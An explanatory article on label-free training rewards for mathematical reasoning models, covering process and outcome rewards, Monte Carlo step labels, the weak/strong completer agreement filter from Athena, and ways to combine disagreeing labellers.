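# Training rewards from model agreement and self-critique instead of labels

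## What an agreement-based reward is and which labels it replaces

An agreement-based reward is a training signal for a language model that comes from comparing model outputs with one another. The usual alternative compares an output with something a person has supplied, such as a known answer or a grade for each line of working. Researchers have tried agreement-based rewards mostly on mathematics, where a model writes out its reasoning in steps before it answers. Human labels for such reasoning are expensive, and for problems at the edge of expert ability, perhaps nobody can supply them reliably.

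Agreement can replace a label only if models that agree tend to be right. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) find that every method they review that rewards an answer for matching other sampled answers relies on this assumption. The assumption is empirical, and whether it holds can vary from problem to problem.

The training is reinforcement learning. The model samples a full solution to a problem, called a rollout. Some procedure gives the rollout a number, called the reward, and an optimiser adjusts the model to make highly rewarded rollouts more likely. In the simplest case, the procedure is a fixed rule. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the technical report on a reasoning model of that name, describes telling the model to put its final answer in a box so that a program can check it. The check requires a reference answer, meaning the known correct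 answer to the problem. Someone has to supply this answer in advance, though no one has to read the rollout.

### Outcome rewards and process rewards

Take a small problem. Maya buys 4 pens at 3 dollars each and pays with a 20-dollar note; how much change does she get? The reference answer is 8. Suppose a model writes:

1. The pens cost 4 × 3 dollars.
2. 4 × 3 = 14.
3. 20 − 14 = 6, so the change is 6 dollars.

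An outcome reward depends only on the final answer and gives this solution 0. It is a trajectory reward, meaning one number for the whole solution, so it penalizes the correct first step as much as the faulty second one. A process reward scores each step separately, here giving 1 to step 1 and 0 to step 2. Step 3 is awkward to score because the subtraction is correct but starts from a wrong number. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, avoided this problem by supervising steps only up to the first mistake.

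If the model makes a second error and writes 20 − 14 = 8, the final answer is right and the outcome reward is 1, even though the solution has two errors in three lines. Such false positives are a persistent weakness of outcome rewards, because training on them reinforces bad reasoning that happened to reach the right number.

Either kind of reward can come from a trained model. An outcome reward model (ORM) predicts whether a whole solution reaches the right answer, and a process reward model (PRM) predicts whether each step is correct. Both are verifiers, a term for any model that judges a solution's steps or answer. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, trained verifiers to judge whole solutions, then sampled many solutions per problem and kept the one the verifier ranked highest.

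The value of step-level scoring depends partly on the goal. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) concluded that outcome feedback achieves low final-answer error with fewer labels, but that low reasoning error requires process feedback or some approximation of it. Lightman and colleagues used harder problems and far more human labels, and found a clear advantage for process supervision. On recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 sampled solutions per question, their PRM picked a correct answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for their ORM and 61.3% for a plain majority vote. The two reward models had different training sets, so the type of supervision may not explain the whole gap between them. In a smaller experiment with matched data, process supervision still did better at every data size, although a large PRM supplied the labels instead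 of humans.

### How a reward changes the model

A widely used algorithm for turning rewards into updates is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each problem the model samples a group of G rollouts, and each rollout receives a reward r. GRPO converts the reward of rollout i into an advantage, its score relative to the rest of the group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

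Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, with limits on how much the model can change. An older algorithm, PPO, typically trains a second model of similar size to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group average instead, so it doesn't need the second model. If two rollouts out of eight earn a reward of 1 and the other six earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the two rewarded rollouts get an advantage of +1.73 and the other six get −0.58. If all eight earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards for that problem. The advantage is calculated the same way whether or not the labels are correct, so a wrong label affects the model as strongly as a right one.

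### From human step labels to automatic ones

The best-known human step labels are in PRM800K, a dataset that Lightman and colleagues released in 2023. Labellers marked each step of a model's solution as positive, negative or neutral. The training set holds 800,000 of these labels on 75,000 solutions to about 12,000 problems, or roughly eleven labels per solution. To make the labelling more useful, the researchers preferred to show labellers solutions that their current PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. Identifying these solutions required reference answers, so even this human-labelled dataset depended partly on them. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes human step data as high in fidelity but limited in scale, and often used as a starting point for more automatic methods.

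Agreement also came into use as a way to choose answers without any training. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled many reasoning paths for the same question and returned the most frequent final answer, ignoring the reasoning. They hypothesised that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, agree on the final answer more often than incorrect ones do. With 40 samples per question, the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. The term self-consistency now covers votes over judgments as well as answers. Voting requires outputs that a program can recognise as equal, which is easy for numbers and hard for essays or proofs.

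Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, automated the step labels. They defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the right answer, and they measured that potential with a completer, a model that continues a partial solution to a final answer. The completer receives the problem and the solution up to step i, and writes T separate continuations. Call their final answers y₁ to y_T and the reference answer y\*. The result is a Monte Carlo step label, so called because it rests on random sampling, and it has two forms:

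$$\text{soft}_i = \frac{\text{number of } y_j \text{ equal to } y^*}{T} \qquad\qquad \text{hard}_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if any } y_j = y^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the pens example with T = 8, suppose that seven of the eight continuations from step 1 reach 8 dollars. The soft label is 0.875 and the hard label is 1, both reasonable. After step 2, most continuations carry the 14 forward and end at 6, but one recomputes the product and reaches 8. The soft label drops to 0.125, but the hard label is still 1, so a false statement enters the training data as a good step.

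Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) describe this bias in general terms in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*. A hard label records the best of T outcomes, so it overestimates the step. A soft label can underestimate the step on difficult problems, because a limited completer seldom finds the answer even when the steps so far are sound. Both labels therefore depend on the completer as well as the step.

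It also takes a lot of computation. A solution with K steps needs T completions for each step, or T × K in total, whereas an outcome label only requires checking the solution's answer. With ten steps and eight completions per step, one solution requires 80 extra trajectories. Yuan and colleagues report that collecting step data this way takes 38.8 times as much computation as training an ORM.

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang and colleagues assessed the labels by checking 160 steps from GSM8K by hand. With a 70-billion-parameter completer and four completions per step, the hard labels were right 86% of the time. More completions made the labels less accurate, which the researchers attributed to false positives of the kind just described. Label quality also fell markedly when they removed the test questions from the completer's training data. This is discouraging for labelling new problems, but 160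 grade-school steps is a small sample.

Although the labels were noisy, reinforcement learning with the resulting step rewards raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K from 77.9% to 84.1%, compared with 81.8% with an outcome reward model.

Self-critique is a model's written criticism of its own solution or earlier judgment. It began as an aid to human graders. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to criticise summaries, and the criticisms helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. A person still decided whether a criticism was fair, but using the criticism directly as a reward removes this human check.

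### What "label-free" can mean

Authors use nearly the same words for quite different arrangements. The "free process rewards" of Yuan and colleagues need no step labels, but their method learns from solutions already graded against known answers. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FreePRM*, also train "without ground truth process labels" but still need to know whether the final answer is right. They give every step the same label as the final answer, then let the model assign some probability to a neutral "buffer" category to absorb the resulting errors. In the pens example, the correct first step would get the label "wrong".

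In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) use neither step labels nor reference answers. They rely on the probabilities that a language model assigns to "correct" and "incorrect" marks placed after each step. They add that the scoring model's post-training included no step-correctness labels, and they call the setup fully unsupervised "with respect to these labels". This qualification matters because labels used in a model's earlier training can still affect a method that uses no new ones.

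Some rewards need neither a reference answer nor agreement. He et al. distinguish rewards that come from a model's own outputs from those that an outside process supplies, such as a compiler or a proof checker. A proof checker's verdict does not depend on the model's own assessment, but the problem must be stated in formal language, and most problems are not.

Agreement-based rewards differ mainly in how much outside information remains once the human step labels are gone. *Athena* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) keeps a Monte Carlo step label only where a weak and a strong completer produce the same one. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) drops the reference answer and has a larger model check each solution repeatedly. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) rewards a rollout for matching the most frequent answer among the model's own rollouts.

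| Meaning of "label-free" | What the reward still rests on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No human step labels | A reference answer for every problem | Athena-PRM, from Wang and colleagues |
| No human step labels and no reference answer | A verifier stronger than the model that wrote the solution | ScalePRM in its main setting, from Rahman and colleagues |
| No human step labels, no reference answer and no stronger model | The model's own samples | TTRL, from Zuo and colleagues |

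Claims about one row do not carry over to the next. Athena-PRM's two completers can share an error, for instance by both recovering from the same bad step, but the reference answer prevents a wrong final answer from counting as right. ScalePRM's main setting lacks that check, so if the verifier misreads a step in the same way on most of its attempts, the vote confirms the misreading. The remaining protection is that the verifier is a different and more capable model than the one it grades. TTRL lacks that protection too, because the labels come from the same model whose mistakes the training should remove. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, make the general point that feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors and exploitation as it depends less on independent evidence.

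The rows describe experiments more than methods. For example, Rahman and colleagues' main result used a 32-billion-parameter verifier, but they also ran their procedure with the 14-billion-parameter generator as its own verifier. The second run is the relevant one when no stronger model exists.

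## Labelling steps with a weak and a strong completer

Monte Carlo step labels depend on the completer as well as the step, since a strong completer can recover from a wrong step and a weak one can fail after a correct step. In *Athena*, Wang and colleagues reason that a step's correctness can't depend on which model finishes the solution, so they label each step with both a weak and a strong completer and discard the steps where the two labels differ.

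The paper illustrates the problem with a question that asks for the smallest possible sum of two perfect squares whose difference is 133. A partial solution writes x² − y² = 133 and correctly factors the left side into (x + y)(x − y). Then it factors 133 as 13 × 10, which is 130, and sets x + y = 13 and x − y = 10.

The weak completer continues from there to x = 23/2 and y = 3/2, makes another mistake when adding the squares, and answers 529/4. The strong completer goes back to 133 because x and y have to be whole numbers, and finds the factor pairs 133 × 1 and 19 × 7. The pair 19 × 7 gives x = 13 and y = 6, and so the correct answer, 169 + 36 = 205. The false factorisation is therefore labelled a correct step using the strong completer and a wrong step using the weak one.

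In this case the weak completer gives the better label. But suppose the solution stops one line earlier, at the correct equation (x + y)(x − y) = 133. A weak model might get the factorisation wrong on every attempt and so label a good step "wrong", while the strong model would label it correctly. The filter drops the step in both cases, regardless of which label is correct.

### The procedure

The method starts from problems with known answers. Wang and colleagues took theirs from eight public datasets that combine images with text and three that are text only. They removed proof problems and rewrote multiple-choice questions as open ones, to stop models from guessing. Guessing would be especially harmful here because a hard label marks a step as correct if even one continuation reaches the right answer. With four options and eight blind guesses, at least one would be right 90% of the time.

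The labelling then goes as follows:

1. Sample eight solutions to each problem from a pool of models of different sizes, and remove solutions that are repetitive, nearly identical to others, or of an extreme length.
2. Cut a solution after step i, and have the weak completer continue it T times to a final answer. Do the same with the strong completer.
3. Compare every final answer with the reference answer, which gives one hard label for step i from each completer.
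4. Keep step i for training only if the two labels are the same.

The weak completer for the training data was Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and the strong one was Qwen2.5-VL-72B. The two models come from the same family, accept images, and have 3 and 72 billion parameters. The resulting dataset, Athena-5K, has about 5,000 samples.

The method still uses reference answers. The completers have to agree on whether the step leads to the reference answer, so if both reached the same wrong answer every time, such as 529/4, both would label the step wrong.

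Using two completers also takes more compute per label. A ten-step solution with T = 8 needs 160 continuations instead of 80, and the larger model writes half of them.

### How accurate the agreed labels are

To test the labels, Wang and colleagues compared them with the human step labels in PRM800K. They drew 50 queries at random and set T to 8, with Mistral-7B-Instruct as the weak completer and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the strong one. The weak completer's labels were right 78.2% of the time and the strong completer's 83.4%, but where the two agreed, the labels were right 94.1% of the time.

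A repeat of the test added a second weak completer, Qwen2-7B (80.1% alone), and a second strong one, Llama-3-70B (84.7% alone). Agreement between the two weak models raised accuracy to only 82.3%, and agreement between the two strong models raised it to only 85.6%. All four pairs of one weak and one strong model reached between 93.8% and 95.2%. Using more than two completers did not significantly improve accuracy further.

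The test is small, with only fifty queries. At PRM800K's average of about eleven labels per solution, one solution per query would give about 550 steps, and steps from the same solution tend to be right or wrong together. The differences among the mixed pairs are too small to interpret, but the gap of eight points or more between the mixed pairs and the others is much harder to attribute to chance.

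Neither completer alone clearly beats a rule that calls every step correct, either. Wang and colleagues count PRM800K's labels as 76% good, 12% neutral and 12% bad, so that rule would score between 76% and 88% on the whole dataset, depending on how one counts the neutral steps. The weak completer's 78.2% and the strong completer's 83.4% both fall in that range. The agreed labels do better than the rule, although the steps the filter keeps may have a different mix of good and bad from the full dataset.

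### What the accuracies imply about shared errors

The published accuracies are enough to work out how often two completers mislabel the same step and how many steps the filter discards. Let a and b be the two completers' individual accuracies, q the accuracy of the labels they agree on, and x the share of all steps that both mislabel. There are only two possible labels, so when both completers mislabel a step, they give it the same label and the filter keeps it.

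At least one completer is right on a share 1 − x of the steps. Both are therefore right on a + b − (1 − x) of them, which equals s + x if s stands for a + b − 1. The filter keeps the steps on which both are right and the steps on which both are wrong, so:

$$\text{coverage} = s + 2x, \qquad q = \frac{s + x}{s + 2x}, \qquad \text{and hence} \qquad x = \frac{s(1-q)}{2q-1}$$

For Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-72B, s is 0.782 + 0.834 − 1 = 0.616. The share of steps that both completers mislabel, x, is 0.616 × 0.059 / 0.882, or about 4.1%. The filter keeps about 70% of the steps.

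A useful comparison is the accuracy one would expect if the two completers' errors had nothing to do with each other. Both would then be right on ab of the steps and both wrong on (1 − a)(1 − b), which gives

$$q_{\text{independent}} = \frac{ab}{ab + (1-a)(1-b)}$$

The last three columns of the table come from these formulas, and the other figures from the label test.

| Pair | Accuracy alone | Accuracy where they agree | Expected if errors were independent | Steps both mislabel | Steps kept |
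|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two weak: Mistral-7B, Qwen2-7B | 78.2%, 80.1% | 82.3% | 93.5% | 16% | 90% |
| Two strong: Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3-70B | 83.4%, 84.7% | 85.6% | 96.5% | 14% | 96% |
| Mixed: Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-72B | 78.2%, 83.4% | 94.1% | 94.7% | 4% | 70% |
| Mixed: Mistral-7B, Llama-3-70B | 78.2%, 84.7% | 93.8% | 95.2% | 4% | 72% |
| Mixed: Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-72B | 80.1%, 83.4% | 95.2% | 95.3% | 3% | 70% |
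| Mixed: Qwen2-7B, Llama-3-70B | 80.1%, 84.7% | 94.7% | 95.7% | 4% | 72% |

The calculation assumes that every label is either right or wrong, so it needs a rule for PRM800K's neutral steps. It also assumes that all the accuracies refer to the same set of steps. If either assumption fails, the figures change, but probably not by enough to close the gap between 4% and 14%.

Two models of similar strength make largely the same mistakes. When Qwen2.5-72B mislabels a step, Llama-3-70B also mislabels it about 83% of the time, compared with 15% over all steps. For the two weak models, the figures are 73% and 20%. Models of similar strength agree on at least 90% of steps, but their agreement adds very little to what one of them provides alone. In the mixed pair, the weak and strong models' mistakes are nearly unrelated. When Mistral-7B mislabels a step, Qwen2.5-72B also mislabels it 19% of the time,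 close to its overall error rate of 17%.

This result doesn't confirm that the two completers have opposite biases, because strictly opposite biases would do better than independent errors. If the weak completer's only errors were failures after right steps, and the strong one's only errors were recoveries from wrong steps, they would never mislabel the same step. The agreed labels would all be right, and the filter would keep 62% of the steps. The real pair does slightly worse than independence. Opposite biases may reduce the number of shared errors while something else, such as a misleading problem, increases it, so that the two effects cancel, but the label test can't separate them.

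The same arithmetic shows why the method discards disputed steps instead of trusting the stronger model. Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-72B disagree on 30% of steps, and on each of these exactly one of them is right. Qwen2.5-72B is right about 59% of the time, so keeping its labels on those steps would be only a little better than choosing at random.

All of this depends on the completers' accuracy, and another test on PRM800K found much lower figures. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) checked hard labels from seven Qwen completers with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. Accuracy ranged from 61.0% to 66.5% and did not rise steadily with model size. The general-purpose models with 7 and 14 billion parameters both scored 61.0%, while a mathematics model with 1.5 billion scored 66.5%. If two completers with accuracies of 66.5% and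 63.1% made independent errors, their agreed labels would be right only 77% of the time, and the filter would discard nearly half the steps.

The two studies used different samples from PRM800K and mostly different completers, which may account for part of the difference. Xie and colleagues still found that accuracy stayed roughly flat as completer size increased, which fits the idea of opposite biases quite well. A stronger completer fails less often after right steps and recovers more often from wrong ones, so its labelling accuracy can stay about the same while it rejects fewer right steps and accepts more wrong ones.

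### How much of the saving is due to the filter

Wang and colleagues trained a PRM on the 5,000 filtered samples and compared it with one trained on 300,000 samples with ordinary Monte Carlo labels. The main test was MathVista, a set of mathematics problems with images. Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrote eight solutions to each problem, and each PRM picked one. The PRM trained on filtered data reached 75.2%, and the one trained on the larger set reached 75.5%. Labelling took 10 hours instead of 20 days on eight GPUs, which Wang and colleagues report as a 45-fold reduction, and training took 12 minutes instead of 12 hours.

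The filtered set is 60 times smaller, but labelling it took only 45 times less computation, so each sample took about a third more computation to label. The whole saving comes from stopping at 5,000 samples. The filter might make it safe to stop there, which can be tested by training on 5,000 samples chosen without it. Wang and colleagues ran that comparison on two visual mathematics benchmarks, MathVista and WeMath. They also tried starting the PRM from a trained ORM and repeating samples that contain wrong steps.

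| What selects the answer | Extra training measures | MathVista | WeMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, no reward model | – | 71.6 | 44.7 |
| PRM, 5,000 random samples | None | 73.1 | 45.2 |
| PRM, 5,000 filtered samples | None | 74.1 | 45.8 |
| PRM, 5,000 random samples | ORM start | 73.6 | 45.4 |
| PRM, 5,000 filtered samples | ORM start | 74.8 | 46.2 |
| PRM, 5,000 filtered samples | ORM start, repeated negatives | 75.2 | 46.4 |
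| PRM, 300,000 unfiltered samples | ORM start, repeated negatives | 75.5 | 46.4 |

Without the extra measures, the PRM trained on filtered data beats a majority vote by 2.5 points on MathVista, and one trained on 5,000 random samples beats it by 1.5. The filter therefore adds 1.0 point, or 1.2 when the PRM starts from an ORM. No run combines random samples with both extra measures. Repeating negatives gained 0.4 points with filtered data, and if it gained as much with random data, the random set would reach about 74.0 with both measures. On that estimate, cutting the data from 300,000 samples to 5,000 lowers the score by 1.5 points, and the filter recovers 1.2 of them.

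The filter matters, but even without it, most of the 60-fold reduction in data would have done little harm. MathVista's test has 1,000 problems, so a one-point gain means ten more correct answers. But the filtered set beat random data in all four comparisons, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

With 10,000 filtered samples, accuracy overtook the result from 300,000 unfiltered ones, and it kept rising up to 60,000. This is better evidence for the filter than the result at 5,000, because adding unfiltered data evidently stops helping before accuracy gets that high. Testing unfiltered sets of the same sizes would show how much of the rise comes from agreement.

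Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, provide curves of that kind for a different dataset. It has 565,000 solutions, with hard labels based on 16 continuations per step from a single completer. They trained PRMs on random subsets and tested them on VisualProcessBench, where people have marked the right and wrong steps in solutions to visual problems. Scores are F1, which combines the share of flagged items that are correct with the share of relevant items that the model finds.

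With InternVL2.5-8B as the base model, training on the full dataset raised F1 from 52.3 to 65.1, and training on a random 5% of it raised F1 to 63.3, which is 86% of the gain. A random 5% helped much less with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the base model that Wang and colleagues used. F1 rose from 49.7 to 53.5 with 5% of the data, to 64.4 with a random 25%, and to 65.6 with all of it. On four benchmarks, PRMs based on InternVL2.5-8B chose among 16 solutions about as well when trained on a random quarter of the data as when trained on all of it.

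Monte Carlo datasets therefore contain a great deal of redundancy, but small random subsets can fail badly, and this is where selection pays. Li and colleagues select solutions with a score that needs no second completer:

$$\text{BIS} = \big(p(1-p) + \alpha\big) \times R$$

Here p is the share of steps with a positive label, R is the average success rate of the continuations from those positive steps, and α is a constant set to 0.05. A four-step solution with three positive steps and an average success rate of 0.8 scores 0.19. A solution whose steps are all positive and whose continuations all succeed scores 0.05. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 5% of the data, this selection raised F1 from 53.5 to 64.4. With 50% of the data, it raised F1 by only half a point.

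Selecting data on reliability alone can do worse than selecting at random. In their ablation with InternVL2.5-8B, keeping the quarter of the data with the highest R, ignoring p, gave an F1 of 62.8, compared with 63.4 for a random quarter. The most reliable positive labels tend to come from solutions with few errors, and a PRM learns little from those.

A strong completer can usually finish whatever a weak one can, so the agreement filter mostly removes steps that only the strong model can finish. The remaining positive labels belong to steps that even the weak model can finish, and the remaining negative labels belong to steps that even the strong model can't. The filter therefore removes many of the intermediate cases that a good PRM has to judge, such as a correct idea in a hard problem or a small mistake in an easy one.

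Athena-5K keeps a reasonable balance, with 21% of its steps labelled as incorrect, compared with 19% in the unfiltered set. On VisualProcessBench, Athena-PRM scored 65.9, about the same as the PRM that Li and colleagues trained from the same base model on all 565,000 solutions. However, Athena-PRM also benefited from being initialised from an ORM trained on about 600,000 queries with outcome labels.

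### Choosing the two completers

Even if one weak and one strong completer work better than two alike, the strong one can be too strong to label steps reliably. Wang and colleagues tried DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained to reason at length and reconsider its own work. It labelled more than 98% of the steps as correct, because it usually reached the right answer regardless of the earlier steps.

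A strong completer that labels fewer than 2% of steps as wrong makes the filter nearly useless. A step becomes a negative example only if both completers label it wrong, so fewer than 2% of steps can become negative examples, however good the weak completer is. Almost every step that the weak completer labels correct passes the filter, including wrong steps from which it still reached the right answer.

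This model has only 7 billion parameters, and the 72-billion-parameter completers had caused no such trouble. Size is therefore a poor guide to strength, which here means how often a model recovers from a wrong step. A quick check is to label a small sample first and look at the share of positive labels from each completer. If the strong one hardly ever fails, the pair won't work. This may exclude a growing number of models, since reasoning training is meant, among other things, to make models better at noticing and repairing mistakes.

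*Beyond the First Error* (2025) reports the same difficulty with solutions that contain reflection, where later corrections make wrong steps look right. Labelling such solutions also takes a lot of compute. Nearly a million steps, with eight completions each, took about 23,040 A100 GPU-hours, or roughly 83 GPU-seconds per step.

The number of continuations, T, also affects a completer's strength. If a completer reaches the reference answer from a given step with probability r, and its attempts are independent, the chance of a positive hard label is 1 − (1 − r)^T. Suppose the strong completer recovers from a wrong step 30% of the time and the weak one 5%. With T = 8, the strong completer labels the step correct 94% of the time and the weak one 34%. Both label it correct in about 32% of cases and wrong in about 4%, and the filter discards the rest. So when the filter keeps a label for a step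 like this, the label is usually wrong. The weak completer protects against false positives only where its chance of recovery is close to zero, because with a large T even a small chance can often produce a positive label.

Requiring more than one success before calling a step correct lowered F1 when Li and colleagues tried it with a single completer and 16 continuations. The drop was slight with both base models when they required at least two successes, and two to three points when they required three. They attribute this to the mix of steps with low success rates, which includes both wrong steps and right steps in hard problems, so a stricter threshold removes some false positives but adds false negatives. A second completer of different strength provides information that a threshold on the first one doesn't.

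*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) had earlier found a similar need for a completer that is neither too strong nor too weak, though for a different purpose. It rewards a step by how much the step changes a completer's chance of reaching the reference answer. If the completer always succeeds or always fails, its chance is the same before and after the step, so the reward is zero. Steps get different rewards only when the completer succeeds from some and fails from others.

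Setlur and colleagues varied the completer's strength by letting it make K attempts and keep the best. Suppose a model succeeds 10% of the time from one step and 30% from another. With K = 4, the chances rise to 34% and 76%, and the gap widens from 20 to 42 points. With K = 32, they rise to 97% and almost 100%, and the gap shrinks to 3 points. In experiments with Google's Gemma 2B, a search guided by these rewards worked better at K = 4 than at K = 2 or K = 32. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma was a better completer for the 27-billion-parameter model than that model itself. Setlur and colleagues wanted rewards that help a model find answers, and they are sceptical that step rewards should measure correctness at all, so their results don't test the agreement filter. The results do show a completer losing its usefulness in the same way as Wang and colleagues' reasoning model.

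A completer's strength also varies from problem to problem. Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, ran four completers on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which people have marked the first error. They measured how often each completer solved each problem from scratch in 16 attempts, and compared this with its labelling mistakes. Labels that put the first error too early came mainly from problems that were hard for the completer. Labels that put it too late were concentrated on problems that were easy for the completer when this was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but were spread more evenly for the less capable Llama-3.1-8B.

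The same model can therefore act as a weak completer on one problem and a strong one on the next. A fixed pair of models amounts to two strong completers on problems that both solve easily, and to two weak ones on problems that neither can solve. Agreement is probably most informative on problems of intermediate difficulty, which the strong model can usually solve and the weak one usually can't. This is a guess, because the label test by Wang and colleagues doesn't divide its results by difficulty.

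Ding and colleagues correct for the completer's strength instead of filtering on agreement. They divide its success rate after a step by its success rate on the whole problem, and cap the result at 1. If a completer solves a problem 25% of the time both from scratch and after step 3, the step has not lowered its chance of success, and the corrected score is 1. If a completer always solves the problem from scratch but succeeds only 25% of the time after step 3, the score is 0.25, which suggests a mistake. They apply the corrected score only to steps up to and shortly before the first apparent error.

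The correction made it possible to combine labels from completers with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, using one completer for each sample. The resulting PRM reached an average F1 of 59.1 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.8 when the smallest completer did all the labelling and 56.5 for a PRM trained on PRM800K's human labels. The mixed dataset was also about twice as large as the one from the smallest completer alone, so the improvement can't all be attributed to mixing completers.

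To address the strong completer's mistakes, Xie and colleagues have a language model read each continuation that reached the reference answer and check whether it got there by correcting the step in question. If so, the continuation no longer counts as a success for that step. In the 133 example, a continuation that rejects x + y = 13 would no longer count as a success for the step that introduced that equation. With a general-purpose 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the completer, this check raised label accuracy from 61.0% to 68.2% with a checker of the same size, and to 71.0% with a 14-billion-parameter checker. In a separate training run, PRMs built on the corrected labels reached an average F1 of 44.3 on ProcessBench, up from 30.4.

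This might handle reasoning models better than adding a second completer, because it uses the corrections that such models often write down. However, none of the completers in the experiment was a reasoning model, and the method can't help when a completer ignores a wrong step without saying so. It also doesn't help when the completer fails to finish the solution from a right step, which may be one reason accuracy stays near 70%.

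## Discarding or weighting labels when different labellers disagree

The filter on weak and strong completers discards every step on which the two disagree. When any group of labellers disagrees about a step, researchers can drop it, train on it with less weight, or estimate how reliable each labeller is and use those estimates to choose the label.

### Five labellers and three kinds of vote

Suppose five labellers each mark a step as right or wrong. Each is correct 80% of the time, their mistakes are independent, and half of all steps are right. Each vote then multiplies the odds in favour of its answer by 4 (0.8 divided by 0.2). In a 3–2 vote, two votes on each side cancel and one is left, so the odds that the majority is right are 4 to 1. The odds are 64 to 1 after a 4–1 vote and 1,024 to 1 after a 5–0 vote.

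| Vote | Share of steps | Chance that the majority is right (q) | Weight if only unanimous labels count | Weight 2q − 1 | Score 1 − variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 33% | 99.9% | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4–1 | 42% | 98.5% | 0 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| 3–2 | 26% | 80% | 0 | 0.60 | 0.76 |

A label with accuracy q pushes the model in the right direction with probability q and in the wrong direction with probability 1 − q, so its weight is the average net push, 2q − 1.

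The majority labels are 94.2% accurate overall. Dropping the 3–2 votes raises accuracy to 99.1% and keeps 74% of the steps. Keeping only the unanimous votes raises it to 99.9% but leaves only a third of the steps, which discards too many good labels, since the 4–1 labels were nearly all correct. The 3–2 labels are still as accurate as a single labeller's, and weighting keeps them in the training data with a weight of 0.6.

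If three of the five labellers are one model with three different prompts, and always vote alike, a 3–2 vote sets one opinion against two independent ones, and the majority is right only 20% of the time. Weighting by vote count would give these labels a weight of 0.6, although most of them are wrong. Unanimous labels would still be right 98.5% of the time. Discarding disputed labels is therefore safer than weighting them when nobody knows how independent the labellers are.

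The third option is to model each labeller. The standard tool is the Dawid–Skene model from 1979. It uses only the votes to estimate a confusion matrix for each labeller, which records how often that labeller marks right steps as right and wrong steps as wrong. It starts from a guess at the true labels, works out each labeller's error rates against that guess, uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats.

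A vote count doesn't show who voted which way. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) points out that all items with the same split get the same vote entropy, a common measure of disagreement. Suppose two of five labellers are 95% accurate and the other three are only 60% accurate. If the three outvote the two, the minority is right about 99% of the time. A confusion matrix would also suit completers, since a strong completer's "wrong" is usually better evidence than its "right".

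Dawid–Skene assumes that labellers make independent mistakes once the true label is fixed. Three near-copies of one model break this assumption, and because they agree with one another, the method tends to rate them as accurate and give their votes more weight. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found such a failure with a panel of language-model judges. On MNLI, where the task is to decide how one sentence bears on the truth of another, Dawid–Skene scored 70.7%, compared with 72.0% for a plain majority vote. It helped somewhat on a second dataset, AlphaNLI. On three of the four datasets, the best single judge beat every method of combining the votes, though identifying that judge requires reference labels.

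### Consensus between completions and a judge

One way to get labellers that make different mistakes is to have them use different methods. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, paired Monte Carlo labels with a model judge. For each of 860,000 solutions, a completer wrote eight continuations per step, which gave hard labels. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct also read each solution and judged every step. The team kept a solution only if both methods located the error at the same step, which left about 40% of the solutions.

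PRMs trained on different kinds of labels have different weaknesses. On ProcessBench, the PRM trained on all the Monte Carlo labels had an average F1 of 40.1, compared with 46.5 for the one trained on the judge's labels and 56.5 for one trained on the human labels in PRM800K. F1 here is the harmonic mean of how often a model finds the first error in a flawed solution and how often it accepts a correct one. On grade-school problems, the Monte Carlo PRM found more of the errors than the judge-trained PRM, 62.3% against 44.0%. On the olympiad-level problems of Omni-MATH, the Monte Carlo PRM rejected nearly half of the correct solutions, while the judge-trained PRM accepted 95.4% of them.

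The PRM trained on the filtered 40% clearly beat the one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels and roughly matched the one trained on all the judge's labels, so at this scale the judge alone would have done about as well. The filter reduced the amount of training but not the amount of labelling, because the judge had to read every solution before any could be discarded.

The filter looks better in a larger run, where it cut 3 million samples to 1.5 million and the final 7-billion-parameter PRM scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 61.2 for the judge. Ding and colleagues see this kind of filtering as a way to pass a large model's skill at finding errors to a small one. That explains the first result well, but a PRM that beats its judge by 12 points has probably learned something from the completions too. Training a PRM on the judge's labels for all 3 million samples would test this.

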